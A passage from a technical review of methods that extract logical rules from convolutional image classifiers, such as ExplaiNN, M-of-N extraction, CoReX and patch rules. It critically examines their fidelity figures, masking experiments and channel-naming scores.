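VisionLogic was significantly better than all four alternatives in the husky and wolf task, which tested whether people could detect a bias in the network. Its group improved from 75% in the first round to 91% in the third. In the otter and beaver task, VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.16) or control group (p = 0.15). Those two groups were already close to 90%, and only 18 people used VisionLogic in this task, so a real advantage would have been hard to detect. In the fox task, the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.058), and the baseline group had the highest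 average.

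## Rules that link channels across layers

The rules described so far predict a class directly from the channels of one layer. A rule can instead predict another channel, as in "if channels 3 and 8 of this layer are active, channel 20 of the next layer is active". Chains of such rules could describe how a network builds parts from edges and objects from parts. Three works from 2020 and 2021 tried this on convolutional networks.

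### Groups of neurons that are active together

Fischer and colleagues developed an algorithm called ExplaiNN that finds rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are groups of neurons in neighbouring layers. Such a rule means that the neurons in Y are usually active when those in X are. A neuron counts as active if its output is above zero. In a convolutional layer, each neuron is one cell of one feature map, so a rule can show both which channel responds and where.

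ExplaiNN works backwards from the output, so its rules point in the opposite direction to the network's computation. It first finds rules that lead from class labels to groups of neurons in the last hidden layer, then rules that lead from those groups to neurons in the layer below. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show huskies, and that a neuron is active in 90 of these and in 900 of the others. The rule "husky → neuron" holds for 90% of huskies, but only 9% of the photographs that activate the neuron show a husky. The rule describes typical activity inside the network for a husky, which may be quite different from the activity that causes the network to predict "husky".

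### Choosing rules by description length

ExplaiNN also selects its rules by description length, but it describes activations instead of class labels. A description of which neurons were active in which images can list the images for each neuron separately, or state a pattern once and then list the exceptions.

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 20 show huskies. Three neurons are all active in the same 18 husky photographs, and each is also active in two photographs of other things. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 photographs from 100, so specifying which photographs activate one neuron takes 69 bits. If the recipient already has the husky labels, a rule only needs to specify which 18 of the 20 husky photographs it holds for. This takes 8 bits, plus 12 bits for each neuron to specify its two other photographs.

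| Description of the three neurons | Bits, without the rules |
|---|---|
| Three separate lists | 207 |
| Three rules, each "husky → one neuron" | 60 |
| One rule, "husky → all three neurons" | 44 |

The joint rule needs fewer bits even before counting those needed to write down three rules instead of one, so the criterion favours groups. It also rejects chance overlaps. A neuron unrelated to huskies but active in 20 photographs would be active in about four of the husky ones, and a rule for it would increase the bits needed to encode its activity from 69 to 72.

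A rule that required every neuron in a group to be active would fail on many real activations, because one or two neurons are often silent. ExplaiNN therefore lets a rule apply when at least l of the neurons in X are active, and hold when at least k of those in Y are. It picks the l and k that shorten the description most. Requiring all the neurons means "and", and requiring just one means "or". Class labels need the "or", because each photograph has a single label and a rule for "husky and malamute" would never apply. Allowing exceptions adds to the description, which must also record every neuron that departs from the pattern.

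Two layers of ten neurons each already allow about a million rules, and any subset of those could be the best rule set. ExplaiNN searches greedily instead:

1. For each neuron in the lower layer, it lists the labels or neurons in the upper layer that the neuron most reliably accompanies.
2. It tries the first entry on the list as X, then the first two, and so on, with every possible l, and keeps the rule that saves the most bits.
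3. It merges rules with the same or nearly the same X for as long as merging shortens the description.

Fischer and colleagues tested the search on artificial data in which they had planted up to 500 rules. It missed few of them and reported few false ones, and it still performed well when random changes almost hid the signal. On real networks it returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. That is far fewer than the millions that ordinary rule mining can produce, but still too many to read, so the published findings are selected examples.

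### Dog faces and totem poles

To interpret a group of neurons, Fischer and colleagues generated a prototype, an artificial image that strongly activates the whole group. In VGG-S, a network trained on ImageNet, one rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. The prototype for all five neurons showed the characteristic face of these breeds, while prototypes for the single neurons were hard to make out. Other rules separated the neurons that huskies and malamutes share from those specific to each breed. Prototypes for the husky neurons had more pointed ears, and those for the malamute neurons had fluffier fur.

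Chained rules traced the class "totem pole" down through three layers. The prototypes for the two fully connected layers resembled carved animals. In the last convolutional layer, the channels in the rules respond to vertical shapes in the centre of the image and to roof-like structures at the top. A chain for nine dog breeds led to side views of animals, with channels for paws at the bottom of the image and what looked like clouds at the top. Fischer and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting to how people photograph dogs.

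They also compared VGG-S with a version fine-tuned to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Groups of neurons that the rules linked to flowers in the fine-tuned network had almost the same prototypes in the original network, but in paler colours. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how the network routes existing features and taught it few new ones. All these interpretations depend on someone judging artificial images by eye.

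In one experiment, Fischer and colleagues set to zero, for each class, the weights that connect the neurons in its rules to the class output. Accuracy on the class fell to zero in most cases, and it fell much further than when they removed the same number of random weights. The network then often predicted a similar class, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell.

Random weights are a weak comparison, though, because neurons that are usually active for a class tend to have positive weights to it, while a random selection includes many weights that are negative or belong to silent neurons. Removing the largest positive weights would have been a harder test. The experiment also covered only the last step of each chain, so only co-activation supports the links between the hidden layers.

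### M-of-N rules for single units

Odense and Garcez's *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* fits a rule to one unit at a time, using the units that feed into it as conditions. An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of its N literals are. Take a unit with three inputs that are each on (1) or off (0), and suppose that it is active when

1.2 c1 + 1.0 c2 − 0.8 c3 > 0.7.

Channel 3 has a negative weight, so its literal is ¬c3. The rule "at least two of c1, c2 and ¬c3" matches the unit's output on all eight combinations of inputs. The rule "c1" alone is wrong on two of them, when only channel 2 is on and when only channels 1 and 3 are on.

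To trade errors against length, Odense and Garcez minimise

loss = error + β × complexity,

where β sets the price of complexity. They measure complexity by writing the rule in disjunctive normal form and counting its literals, which gives M times the number of ways to choose M items from N. They then take the logarithm and scale it so that the most complex rule possible for the unit scores 1. For the example, with all eight combinations equally common, this gives:

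| Rule | Literals | Complexity | Error | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At least one of c1, c2 | 2 | 0.39 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| At least two of c1, c2, ¬c3 | 6 | 1 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The exact rule wins at the lower price and the single literal at the higher one.

To find the best M-of-N rule for a unit, the search takes the N inputs with the largest weights by magnitude and tries every M, repeating this for each N. A unit with 128 inputs then has about 8,000 candidate rules, few enough to test them all. The search finds the best rule if every combination of inputs can occur, but may miss it when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in images.

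For one unit in the first layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the search returned a 5-of-13 rule, a 3-of-4 rule and a single literal as β increased. The paper prints their errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the correct figures are probably 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%, because it also prints 0.013% for a final layer where its own table implies about 1.3%. The drop in complexity is larger than it looks in this notation, since in disjunctive normal form the 5-of-13 rule has 6,435 literals and the 3-of-4 rule has twelve.

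### Where in the network short rules work

Odense and Garcez compared the layers of three small networks trained on handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 units and an output layer. The first used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The second used tanh, which levels off at both ends. The third learned its first three layers as an autoencoder, by reconstructing images without labels.

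The lowest achievable error was about the same for ReLU and tanh in every layer, but the tanh network allowed much simpler rules in the first three layers. This is probably because tanh pushes values towards its two extremes, so fewer inputs are marginally relevant. In both networks, the fully connected layer was the hardest to describe. Many of its inputs were too weak to include in a rule, but together they changed the result. Logical rules of any length are poorly suited to describing this combined effect, and Odense and Garcez tentatively conclude that rule extraction may be impractical for hidden layers in general.

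The output layer was much easier, as tests on three datasets showed:

| Dataset | Agreement, β = 0 | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because they measure agreement on one output unit at a time. With ten equally common digits, a rule that never fires would agree with the unit for "7" on about 90% of images. The result also depends on how the network was trained. No rules of any complexity were accurate for the output layer on top of the autoencoder.

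In a preliminary experiment, M-of-N rules replaced the output layer of the digit network. The original network misclassified all 1,000 images altered to mislead it, while the rules classified 376 of them correctly. Odense and Garcez see this as a possible defence against such attacks. But it also means the rules gave a different answer from the network on at least 376 images, so they don't accurately explain the network's behaviour on those images.

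### Rules that slide across the image

Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues' *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* introduced the Deep Convolutional DNF Learner, which gives each filter its own formula. Its networks have layers with binary outputs, and dithering turns the input images into black and white dots.

A filter with a 3-by-3 window on a black-and-white image has nine inputs, x1 to x9, numbered row by row. A rule such as (x6 ∧ ¬x8) ∨ x9 is true wherever the middle-right pixel is white and the bottom-middle pixel is black, or the bottom-right pixel is white. The same rule applies at every position, so its length depends on the window size, not the image size. Max pooling needs no learning, because the maximum of several binary inputs is their logical "or".

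The examples for learning a filter's rule are the windows, and their labels are the filter's own outputs. The user fixes the number of conjunctions, and a local search improves a random formula step by step:

1. It picks a window at random from those that the formula gets wrong.
2. If the filter is on there but the formula is false, it loosens one conjunction by deleting literals. For example, if the conjunction is x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 and all three dots are white, deleting ¬x3 fixes the error.
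3. If the filter is off but the formula is true, it tightens a conjunction that matches the window by adding a literal.
4. It repeats this and returns the formula that made the fewest errors on separate validation data.

In steps 2 and 3, the algorithm makes about half its choices at random, which helps it escape formulas that no single sensible change would improve. If it makes no progress in 600 steps, it starts again from a new random formula.

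The comparison used networks with two convolutional layers that separated one class from all others, on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. A baseline learner received only the images and the network's predictions. The layer-by-layer rules had higher fidelity on all three datasets, whether the learner was the local search or a decision tree. The advantage was largest on CIFAR10, the hardest of the three, but an earlier preprint of the paper reported the smallest advantage there, so the ranking of the datasets is not firm.

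The two approaches had similar accuracy on the true labels, though the layer-by-layer rules did slightly better on CIFAR10, and the network was more accurate than either. In a task with only two classes, if one set of rules agrees with the network more often than another but is equally accurate, half of the additional agreements are on images that the network gets wrong. A surrogate should copy the network's mistakes, so this supports Burkhardt and colleagues' case for using the internal layers.

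The formulas were hard to read. Those with few conjunctions often depended on a single dot. For those with many, Burkhardt and colleagues summed the pictures of all the conjunctions. The result looked something like a blurred digit or shoe, but it no longer showed which conditions belong together.

### Association and computation

The three methods can produce different rules for the same unit. Suppose that unit U in an upper layer receives input from channel A and has a weight of zero for channel B, but A and B are almost always active together. ExplaiNN will probably report U → {A, B}, which correctly describes what is active when U is, although B has no influence on U. Odense and Garcez's search ranks B last because its weight is zero, and should leave it out. The local search doesn't use the weights, so A, B and A ∧ B may score equally well unless the training windows include cases where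 the two channels differ.

A rule fitted to a layer's inputs and outputs can pick up the same accidental associations as a mined one. But it is also a definite claim about what the layer computes, so one can test it on new inputs. A 3-by-3 window of black and white dots has only 512 possible patterns, so one could compare the rule with the filter on all of them. The same window over 16 channels has 144 inputs and far too many patterns to list, which is why *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the difficulty of deciding whether a rule holds for a network. ExplaiNN's rules describe only what is usually active together in a given set of images, which can be true whatever the layer computes.

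### How errors compound

Good rules for every layer do not guarantee good rules for the whole network. Assume that each rule agrees with its unit 98% of the time when its inputs are correct, that it has five conditions, and that a separate rule in the layer below supplies each one. Assume also that errors are independent. The table shows the chance that every rule behind one final conclusion is right, and the overall agreement if a wrong condition reverses a conclusion half the time:

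| Layers of rules | Rules involved | All rules right | Final conclusion agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 89% | 93% |
| 3 | 31 | 53% | 84% |
| 4 | 156 | 4% | 70% |

With two equally common outcomes, guessing would agree 50% of the time. Real errors tend to occur on the same unusual images, which slows the decline but does not stop it. ERIC's rules also became less accurate with each layer that Townsend and colleagues added.

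Odense and Garcez avoid the problem by giving each rule the network's own values as inputs. Their error figures therefore measure one layer at a time, not a complete chain. The rules also would not form a chain as they stand, because the threshold for a unit can differ from one rule to the next. One rule might require channel 5 to exceed 0.2 and another might require 0.7. To connect the rules, they suggest using a single threshold per unit.

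Burkhardt and colleagues build a complete chain of rules. They train each layer's rules on the outputs of the formulas for the layer below, using the network's own values as targets, so later rules can compensate for earlier mistakes. This improves the final prediction but makes the later rules harder to interpret. Suppose the formula for channel A wrongly fires on dark patches, where channel B is active. The next layer's rule may become A ∧ ¬B to correct that error, even if the network's own unit uses only A.

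### Related work since 2025

More recent research shares the aims of these three works but mostly uses other methods. *NEUROLOGIC* notes that tracing rules through the layers typically works only for very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, extract a complete chain of rules from small, fully connected networks. They learn a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer, then learn trees that predict each of its conditions from the layer below, and continue down to the inputs. Their example is a network for XOR, which should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In the extracted rules, the output is 0 if one unit in the second hidden layer is low. That unit is low if a unit in the first hidden layer is either below 0.22 or above 0.75, which happens when both inputs are 0 or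 both are 1. A single true-or-false threshold on the first-layer unit would have missed this, because it can't separate the middle range from both extremes.

On a harder version with eight irrelevant inputs, the best network was 96.3% accurate and its rules were 94% accurate. When the answer depended on three inputs instead of two, the most accurate rules reached 83.4%, compared with 91.9% for the network they came from. Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean how close these accuracies are, which doesn't measure whether the rules and the network agree on individual cases. The networks in the first experiment had only one hidden layer, so they barely tested compounding. Trieu and Son leave convolutional networks for future work.

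The rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also have single neurons as conclusions, in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Their conditions are the states of board squares, such as "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", instead of neurons in the layer below. This makes the rules easy to read, but they don't show how the network computes those conditions.

The closest recent counterpart for large convolutional networks, *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), uses weighted links between groups of channels instead of logical rules. It describes each channel in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet by the 50 image patches that activate it most. It then looks for the few channels in the previous layer whose removal would change that set of patches most, using gradients to avoid testing every combination. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the selected channels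 reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random ones had little effect.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the link weights predict the effect of removing several channels at once. For single channels, the weights correlated with the measured change at more than 0.6 in every layer. For larger groups, up to 50 channels, the summed weights correlated less strongly with the change. This could be because the channels' joint effects differ from the sum of their separate effects, or because the set of 50 patches can't change any further once most of it has been replaced.

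Research on generative models and language models now distinguishes features that occur together from features that help compute one another. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's output as a small number of active features, describe only what the layer produced. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, so they can be used to trace which earlier features contributed to which later ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in an image generator and found that transcoders were about as accurate as autoencoders, or slightly more accurate, with the same number of active features. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) draws two graphs for text, one linking concepts that occur together and the other linking concepts in one layer to those they appear to support in a later layer.

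## Rules that state where features lie and how they are arranged

Position rules and whole-image rules cannot express that one feature lies above, to the left of or inside another, yet some classes differ almost only in these relations. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives the example of a tower, which has windows above one another, and a bungalow, which has them side by side.

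In the notation used earlier, a rule about arrangement is

∃p ∃q [A(p) ∧ B(q) ∧ above(p, q)].

Removing the last condition gives the whole-image rule. Replacing it with the condition that p and q are the same position gives the position rule.

### Rules with variables

The letters p and q are variables that can stand for any position, so this is a rule in first-order logic. Rules over a list of true-or-false channels are propositional, which means each literal refers to one fixed item, such as channel 12. Propositional rules over the cells of a 7-by-7 grid could express "A above B" only by listing every case. With 21 choices of a higher and a lower row and 49 choices of the two columns, the formula would need 1,029 conjunctions. With variables, a rule can also refer to a part without specifying what it is, as in "something lies above the nose".

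Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules from positive examples, negative examples and a list of facts about them, called background knowledge. Ferreira dos Santos (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, introduces it with three people. Alice and Bob are Lego builders and Dave is an estate agent. Only Alice enjoys Lego, and only Alice is happy. From these facts, ILP can produce the rule

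happy(X) ← lego_builder(X) ∧ enjoys_lego(X),

where X stands for any person. The shorter rule "anyone who enjoys Lego is happy" would fit just as well.

Aleph, a widely used ILP program, works as follows:

1. It picks a positive example that no rule covers yet.
2. It writes down the most specific rule that the example satisfies, using every permitted fact about it.
3. It looks for a subset of these conditions that covers many positive examples and few or no negative ones.
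4. It removes the examples that the new rule covers and starts again.

If no general rule fits an example, Aleph adds that example to the rule set as a special case.

### Scrambled faces

Rabold and colleagues tested Aleph on a task where only the arrangement of features matters. Their Picasso dataset consists of faces with two eyes, a nose and a mouth pasted in the right or wrong places. They fine-tuned three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNeXt-50, to tell the two classes apart, and each was more than 99% accurate.

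Aleph needs facts about parts, so Rabold and colleagues trained small linear detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on the activations of a layer, using images in which these parts were marked. Each detector combines many channels. The middle of the detected area served as the part's position, and a comparison of positions showed which parts lay above or to the left of others. From 100 images, labelled with the network's answers, Aleph learned this rule for VGG-16:

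face(F) ← nose(A) ∧ mouth(B) ∧ above(A, B) ∧ above(C, A),

where A, B and C are parts of image F. The nose must be above the mouth, and something must be above the nose. The rule doesn't specify what C is, but only an eye is left.

On 1,998 images, the rules agreed with AlexNet 99.05% of the time, with VGG-16 99.60% and with ResNeXt-50 99.75%. If the parts always occupy the same four places, only the correct one of the twelve possible arrangements satisfies the VGG-16 rule. Any correct description of a face would agree with these networks on more than 99% of images, even if it were written without looking inside them, so the high agreement is weaker evidence about how the networks work than it seems. The design of the dataset is better evidence that the networks use the arrangement in some form, because nothing else was meant to distinguish the classes.

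### From a photograph to a rule in CoReX

CoReX, a method from 2024, needs no trained detectors because it treats every channel as a possible concept. Suppose that a VGG-16 network classifies a photograph as a teapot and not a vase. CoReX then

1. distributes the class score backwards through the network, a technique called concept relevance propagation, so that each channel in the last convolutional layer receives a positive share if it supported "teapot" and a negative share if it counted against it,
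2. keeps the channels whose relevance exceeds a threshold, which depends on how relevance is distributed in the dataset,
3. makes a heatmap of where each of these channels contributed to the score, and draws a polygon around the relevant area,
4. compares the polygons and records the relations between them as facts,
5. passes the facts for all images to Aleph, with the network's answers as labels.

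These are the main relations available in step 4:

| Kind | Relations |
|---|---|
| Direction | Above, below, left of, right of, and eight compass sectors such as "top left" |
| Contact | Separate, touching, overlapping, containing, within |
| Distance | Close to |
| Between | Between two others, horizontally or vertically |

One resulting rule is

teapot(A) ← right_of(A, pos(spout), pos(handle)).

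A rule can classify an image as a teapot if the spout channel and the handle channel both contributed positively and the spout is to the right of the handle. A teapot photographed from the other side needs a different rule. Aleph's rules contain only channel numbers, and a person names the channels after looking at images in which each was highly relevant. Aleph's most widely applicable teapot rule required channel 27 to be above channel 311 and covered 97 of the 161 images that the network classified as teapots.

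### What the high fidelity of CoReX means

CoReX's developers tested it on correct and scrambled faces, women and men, teapots and vases, and cancerous and healthy tissue. The rules agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 100% of images. However, the developers learned separate rules for the training and test images, and apparently measured agreement on the same images that Aleph had learned from. Aleph keeps adding rules until it has covered every positive example, so high agreement is almost guaranteed. For the scrambled faces in the training data, the broadest rule covered only 44 of 257 positive images, whereas Rabold and colleagues had needed only one rule over named parts. The facts also contain information about the answer, because a positive relevance already means that the channel raised the class score.

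As in the X-ray studies, rule sets that use different channels can have equally high fidelity. The developers tried a second ILP program, Popper, with two settings that differed in whether it introduced channels or relations first. On the training photographs of women and men, with women as the target class, one setting produced rules with 2 channels and the other produced rules with 286. Both rule sets agreed with the network on 99.75% of images. In another trial, when the developers forbade a concept that came from a border around one photograph, Aleph found substitute rules that covered every image except that photograph.

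Even the relations may matter less than they seem to. "A above B" can be true only if A and B are both present, so Aleph may choose it only because the two channels occur together. The rule that covers the most training images of cancerous tissue (213 of 250) requires one channel to be to the lower right of another. Tissue on a slide has no natural top or bottom, so this direction is unlikely to be a sign of cancer. Relearning the rules without the relations and checking whether fidelity falls could test their value.

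### The masking experiment

The developers also tested whether the networks need the channels in the rules. In the comparison condition, they masked (set to zero) only the channels that had never passed the relevance threshold. In the main condition, they also masked all channels that appeared in the rules. The table gives the network's F1 score, with the number of masked channels in brackets.

| Images and target class | Nothing masked | Irrelevant channels masked | Rule channels masked as well |
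|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, training, correct | 0.993 | 0.992 (164) | 0.299 (208) |
| Faces, test, correct | 0.992 | 0.992 (162) | 0.669 (193) |
| People, training, women | 0.991 | 0.991 (8) | 0.944 (18) |
| People, training, men | 0.991 | 0.991 (8) | 0.990 (17) |
| People, test, women | 0.870 | 0.871 (5) | 0.808 (15) |
| People, test, men | 0.870 | 0.871 (5) | 0.867 (11) |
| Objects, training, teapots | 1.000 | 1.000 (14) | 1.000 (24) |
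| Objects, training, vases | 1.000 | 1.000 (14) | 1.000 (27) |
| Tissue, training, cancerous | 0.997 | 0.987 (1,378) | 0.987 (1,384) |
| Tissue, test, cancerous | 0.971 | 0.937 (1,367) | 0.937 (1,374) |

The developers consider this strong, though not perfect, support for their hypothesis that performance drops when the rule channels are missing. That seems generous, since the drop is clear in only four of the ten cases. The network still classified every teapot and vase image correctly without the spout and handle channels in the teapot rules. For tissue, masking the supposedly irrelevant channels reduced performance more than masking the rule channels.

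The comparison condition is also weak. Rule channels come from those that passed the relevance threshold, so they are likely to matter more than channels that never passed it. A better comparison would mask an equal number of relevant channels that appear in no rule. Masking also removes a channel from the whole image, so the large drop for faces shows that the network needs these channels, but not that it compares their positions as the rules do.

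### What bird experts preferred

To find out whether the explanations are useful, the developers tested them on networks that distinguished groups of sparrows and groups of blackbirds. For each example, four people with experience in ornithology, birding or bird photography ranked a heatmap, a rule in words, the two together and an official description of the species. They preferred the combined explanation and the official description to the heatmap or the rule alone.

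The experts agreed reasonably well about sparrows (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70) but hardly at all about blackbirds (0.18). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. It is unsurprising that the experts preferred the combination of heatmap and rule, because it contains everything in both. They judged only how useful an explanation seemed and did not have to predict the network's answers from it.

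### Relations from general knowledge

CoReX measures relations in the image, whereas Ferreira dos Santos takes them from a knowledge graph, a database of general knowledge with entries such as "wheel is part of a bicycle". The method looks up plausible relations between the objects that a network's channels detect. To check which ones the network has learned, it tests whether the right channels respond to annotated photographs that contain both objects in the given relation. For Action40, a collection of photographs of human activities, only 8% of the relations proposed for whole classes passed. In a photograph of people applauding, one of the three relations that passed was "arm is part of a chair". A network could also pass the check by detecting each object separately, without representing how they are related.

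### A decision tree over rectangles

Another approach records where a feature lies in the image instead of how it relates to other features. The decision tree in *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, from the University of North Texas, is based on a VGG-16 whose last two convolutional layers were fine-tuned on the target images. After fine-tuning, nearly all of the 512 final feature maps contained only zeros. For each remaining map, the method

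1. enlarges the map to the size of the image, 128 by 128 pixels,
2. keeps the brightest 5% of pixels,
3. draws a rectangle around each connected area of bright pixels and calculates the rectangle's area, perimeter and aspect ratio,
4. divides the image into a 2-by-2 grid and records which quarters contain the rectangle's corners.

The tree then learns thresholds for these measurements. It was 89.6% accurate at distinguishing men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 87.6% accurate on the Cats vs. Dogs dataset.

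The CelebA tree first splits on the perimeter of the area around the lips and left cheek. If this perimeter is large, the tree predicts a man when the eyebrow area is small and a woman otherwise. If it is small, the tree predicts a woman when the neck area is small and a man otherwise. The paper prints these branches as two separate rules, each with its own "else", and the rules contradict each other when read separately. For a portrait with a small perimeter and a large neck area, the first rule gives "female" and the second gives "male".

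The rectangles show how a channel's activity is spread out but not how strong it is, because the brightest 5% of the image is always about 819 pixels, whether the channel is strongly or barely active. In the other dataset, the tree predicts a cat if the face's aspect ratio is at most 0.644 and its area is at most 757.5. The paper attributes this to cats' smaller faces. But a rectangle around all 819 pixels would normally have an area larger than 757.5, so the area condition probably detects images in which the bright area has split into several pieces.

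The number of maps retained for CelebA is unclear, because the methods section gives three and the results section gives two. For Cats vs. Dogs, the methods section gives two, but every split in the tree uses map 94, so the tree can't describe an interaction between channels.

The paper nevertheless claims that nobody had yet tried to capture interactions between feature maps, although ERIC had learned rules over combinations of VGG-16 channels in 2020, and Rabold and colleagues presented their rules about faces at a conference that year. Their rules relate one part to another, while each test in the North Texas tree concerns a single rectangle.

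The paper also calls the CelebA tree "essentially faithful" to the network, but it reports only accuracy on the true labels, not how often the tree and the network agree. On Cats vs. Dogs, the network was 93.1% accurate. If the tree's accuracy was measured on the same images, the two could agree on between 80.7% and 94.5% of them.

### Patch rules and visual variety

*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for producing rules in which every condition applies to a fixed place in the image. The method first trains a small network to predict the class from a single patch, usually 7 by 7 pixels, and its location. It then feeds this network's probabilities for all patches, together with the image's pixels, into a second, much more accurate network based on VGG-16. The second network's first layer rounds each input to one of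 a limited number of steps, and the edges of these steps serve as possible thresholds for the rules.

The algorithm builds a rule for each training image by repeatedly adding the condition that most improves fidelity. It then sorts the rules by how many training images they cover and selects from the top until every image is covered. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches to look like parts of a 9. An 8 could also satisfy these conditions, so a fourth condition requires that a patch near the bottom not look like part of an 8.

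Boutay and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FER2013, a set of face images that they divided into happy and not happy. Their fidelity score counts an image as agreement if no rule applies to it. The last column instead gives the share of all test images for which at least one rule applied and the rule set agreed with the network.

| Dataset | Classes | Rules | Training images per rule | Fidelity | No rule applied | Agreed through a rule |
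|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1,825 | 473 | 99.1% | 2.1% | 96.9% |
| FER2013 | 2 | 7,277 | 23 | 91.5% | 16.0% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 22,233 | 6 | 76.6% | 24.4% | 52.1% |

The rules are short, averaging three or four conditions, but there are far too many to read. The number of rules seems to depend more on variety within a class than on the number of classes, since two kinds of facial expression needed four times as many rules as ten digits. Digits are centred and similar in size, so one rule for 0 could cover 3,362 training images. A truck can appear anywhere, at any size and from any side, and one of the published truck rules covers only seven training images. Without variables, one rule can't cover the same object in different parts of the image. Requiring every rule to match the network perfectly on the training images also increases the number of rules.

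The second network was about as accurate as an ordinary VGG-16, but the rules describe only this specially built network. Their conditions also depend on the patch network, which classified only 51% of MNIST patches and 33% of CIFAR-10 patches correctly. One rule for trucks, for example, includes a condition on how much a patch looks like a frog.

### Image regions and objects as literals

Two methods from 2026 ignore the network's channels and build formulas from parts of the image. Zhao, Chen and Xu (2026), in *FocaLogic*, divide a photograph into regions and remove them one at a time for as long as the network's answer stays the same. Different orders of removal can lead to different minimal sets of regions, which the method combines into a formula such as

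I1 ∧ (I4 ∨ (I2 ∧ I3 ∧ (I5 ∨ I6))).

Here, the network gives the same answer if region 1 stays visible along with either region 4, or regions 2 and 3 plus one of regions 5 and 6. The formula applies only to this photograph, because region 4 of another image could show anything. To compare whole networks, Zhao and colleagues measure what share of the area in these minimal sets lies on the labelled object. The average was 72% for an ordinary ResNet18 and 18% for one trained on misleading images, such as images in which acoustic guitars were always green.

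Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use named objects that people have marked in the images as their literals, so each literal keeps the same meaning across images. For each image, they search for the smallest sets of objects that preserve at least 95% of the class score when everything else is blurred. They then select sets that together cover all the images of a class. For bedrooms, the largest terms are "bed" (26% of the images) and "wall ∧ bed" (25%).

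In ordinary logic, the second term would be redundant, because every image with a wall and a bed has a bed. Here it represents images in which the bed alone was not enough to preserve the score. The formula therefore summarises explanations of individual images, and a reader can't use it to work out which objects the network needs in a new image.

To make predictions, Vasu and colleagues arrange the sets for all classes in an ordered list. The list's predictions matched those of a VGG-19 on 73.5% of validation images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes, and on 50.3% from Pascal-Parts, where the literals are parts of objects. For a vision transformer on ADE20K, they matched on 75.7%. Vasu and colleagues convert this last figure to about 85% of the model's behaviour because the model is about 90% accurate, but agreement with a model doesn't need to be corrected for the model's errors.

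Both methods derive "and" by changing the image. "Wall ∧ bed" means that the two objects were enough together but neither was enough alone. This is closer to interaction, in the sense of joint effects, than a rule about channels that are active together. As before, though, a simple sum with a cut-off could produce the same result. The formulas also contain no spatial relations. The objects that remain visible stay where they were, so the network may depend on an arrangement that the formula leaves out.

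## What the channels in a rule mean

Vasu and colleagues' literals are readable because people had already named the objects in the photographs, whereas a channel has only a number. The rule "channel 54 ∧ ¬channel 7 → bedroom" may match the network's output on every image, but it is informative only if someone can say what the two channels respond to.

### Naming a channel by overlap

One way to name channels automatically starts, like NeSyFOLD's, from annotated photographs and enlarged feature maps, but scores the labels differently. For each channel, the procedure

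1. marks every pixel where the map exceeds a threshold as active,
2. counts, for each label, the pixels that are both active and labelled (the intersection) and those that are active, labelled or both (the union),
3. divides the intersection by the union and names the channel after the label with the highest score.

The score, intersection over union or IoU, is 1 if the channel is active on exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if there is no overlap. Suppose that a channel is active on 1,000 pixels in a small set of bedroom photographs:

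| Label | Labelled pixels | Intersection | Union | IoU | Share of active area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 4,000 | 600 | 4,400 | 0.14 | 60% |
| Pillow | 500 | 200 | 1,300 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Lamp | 300 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.08 | 10% |

"Pillow" scores highest, although 80% of the active area shows something else and the channel misses 60% of the pillow area. "Bed" fills most of the active area but scores slightly lower because the channel misses 3,400 pixels of bed. NeSyFOLD's score, which divides by the active area alone, would be higher for "bed".

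A low score doesn't prove that a channel has no clear meaning. The channel may respond to something that nobody outlined, such as folds in fabric, which occur on beds and pillows without covering either. The map's low resolution also limits the score. When a 7-by-7 map is stretched over a 224-by-224 image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a lamp of 16 by 16 pixels lies inside one active cell, the channel can't score above 0.25 for that lamp, however selectively it responds to lamps.

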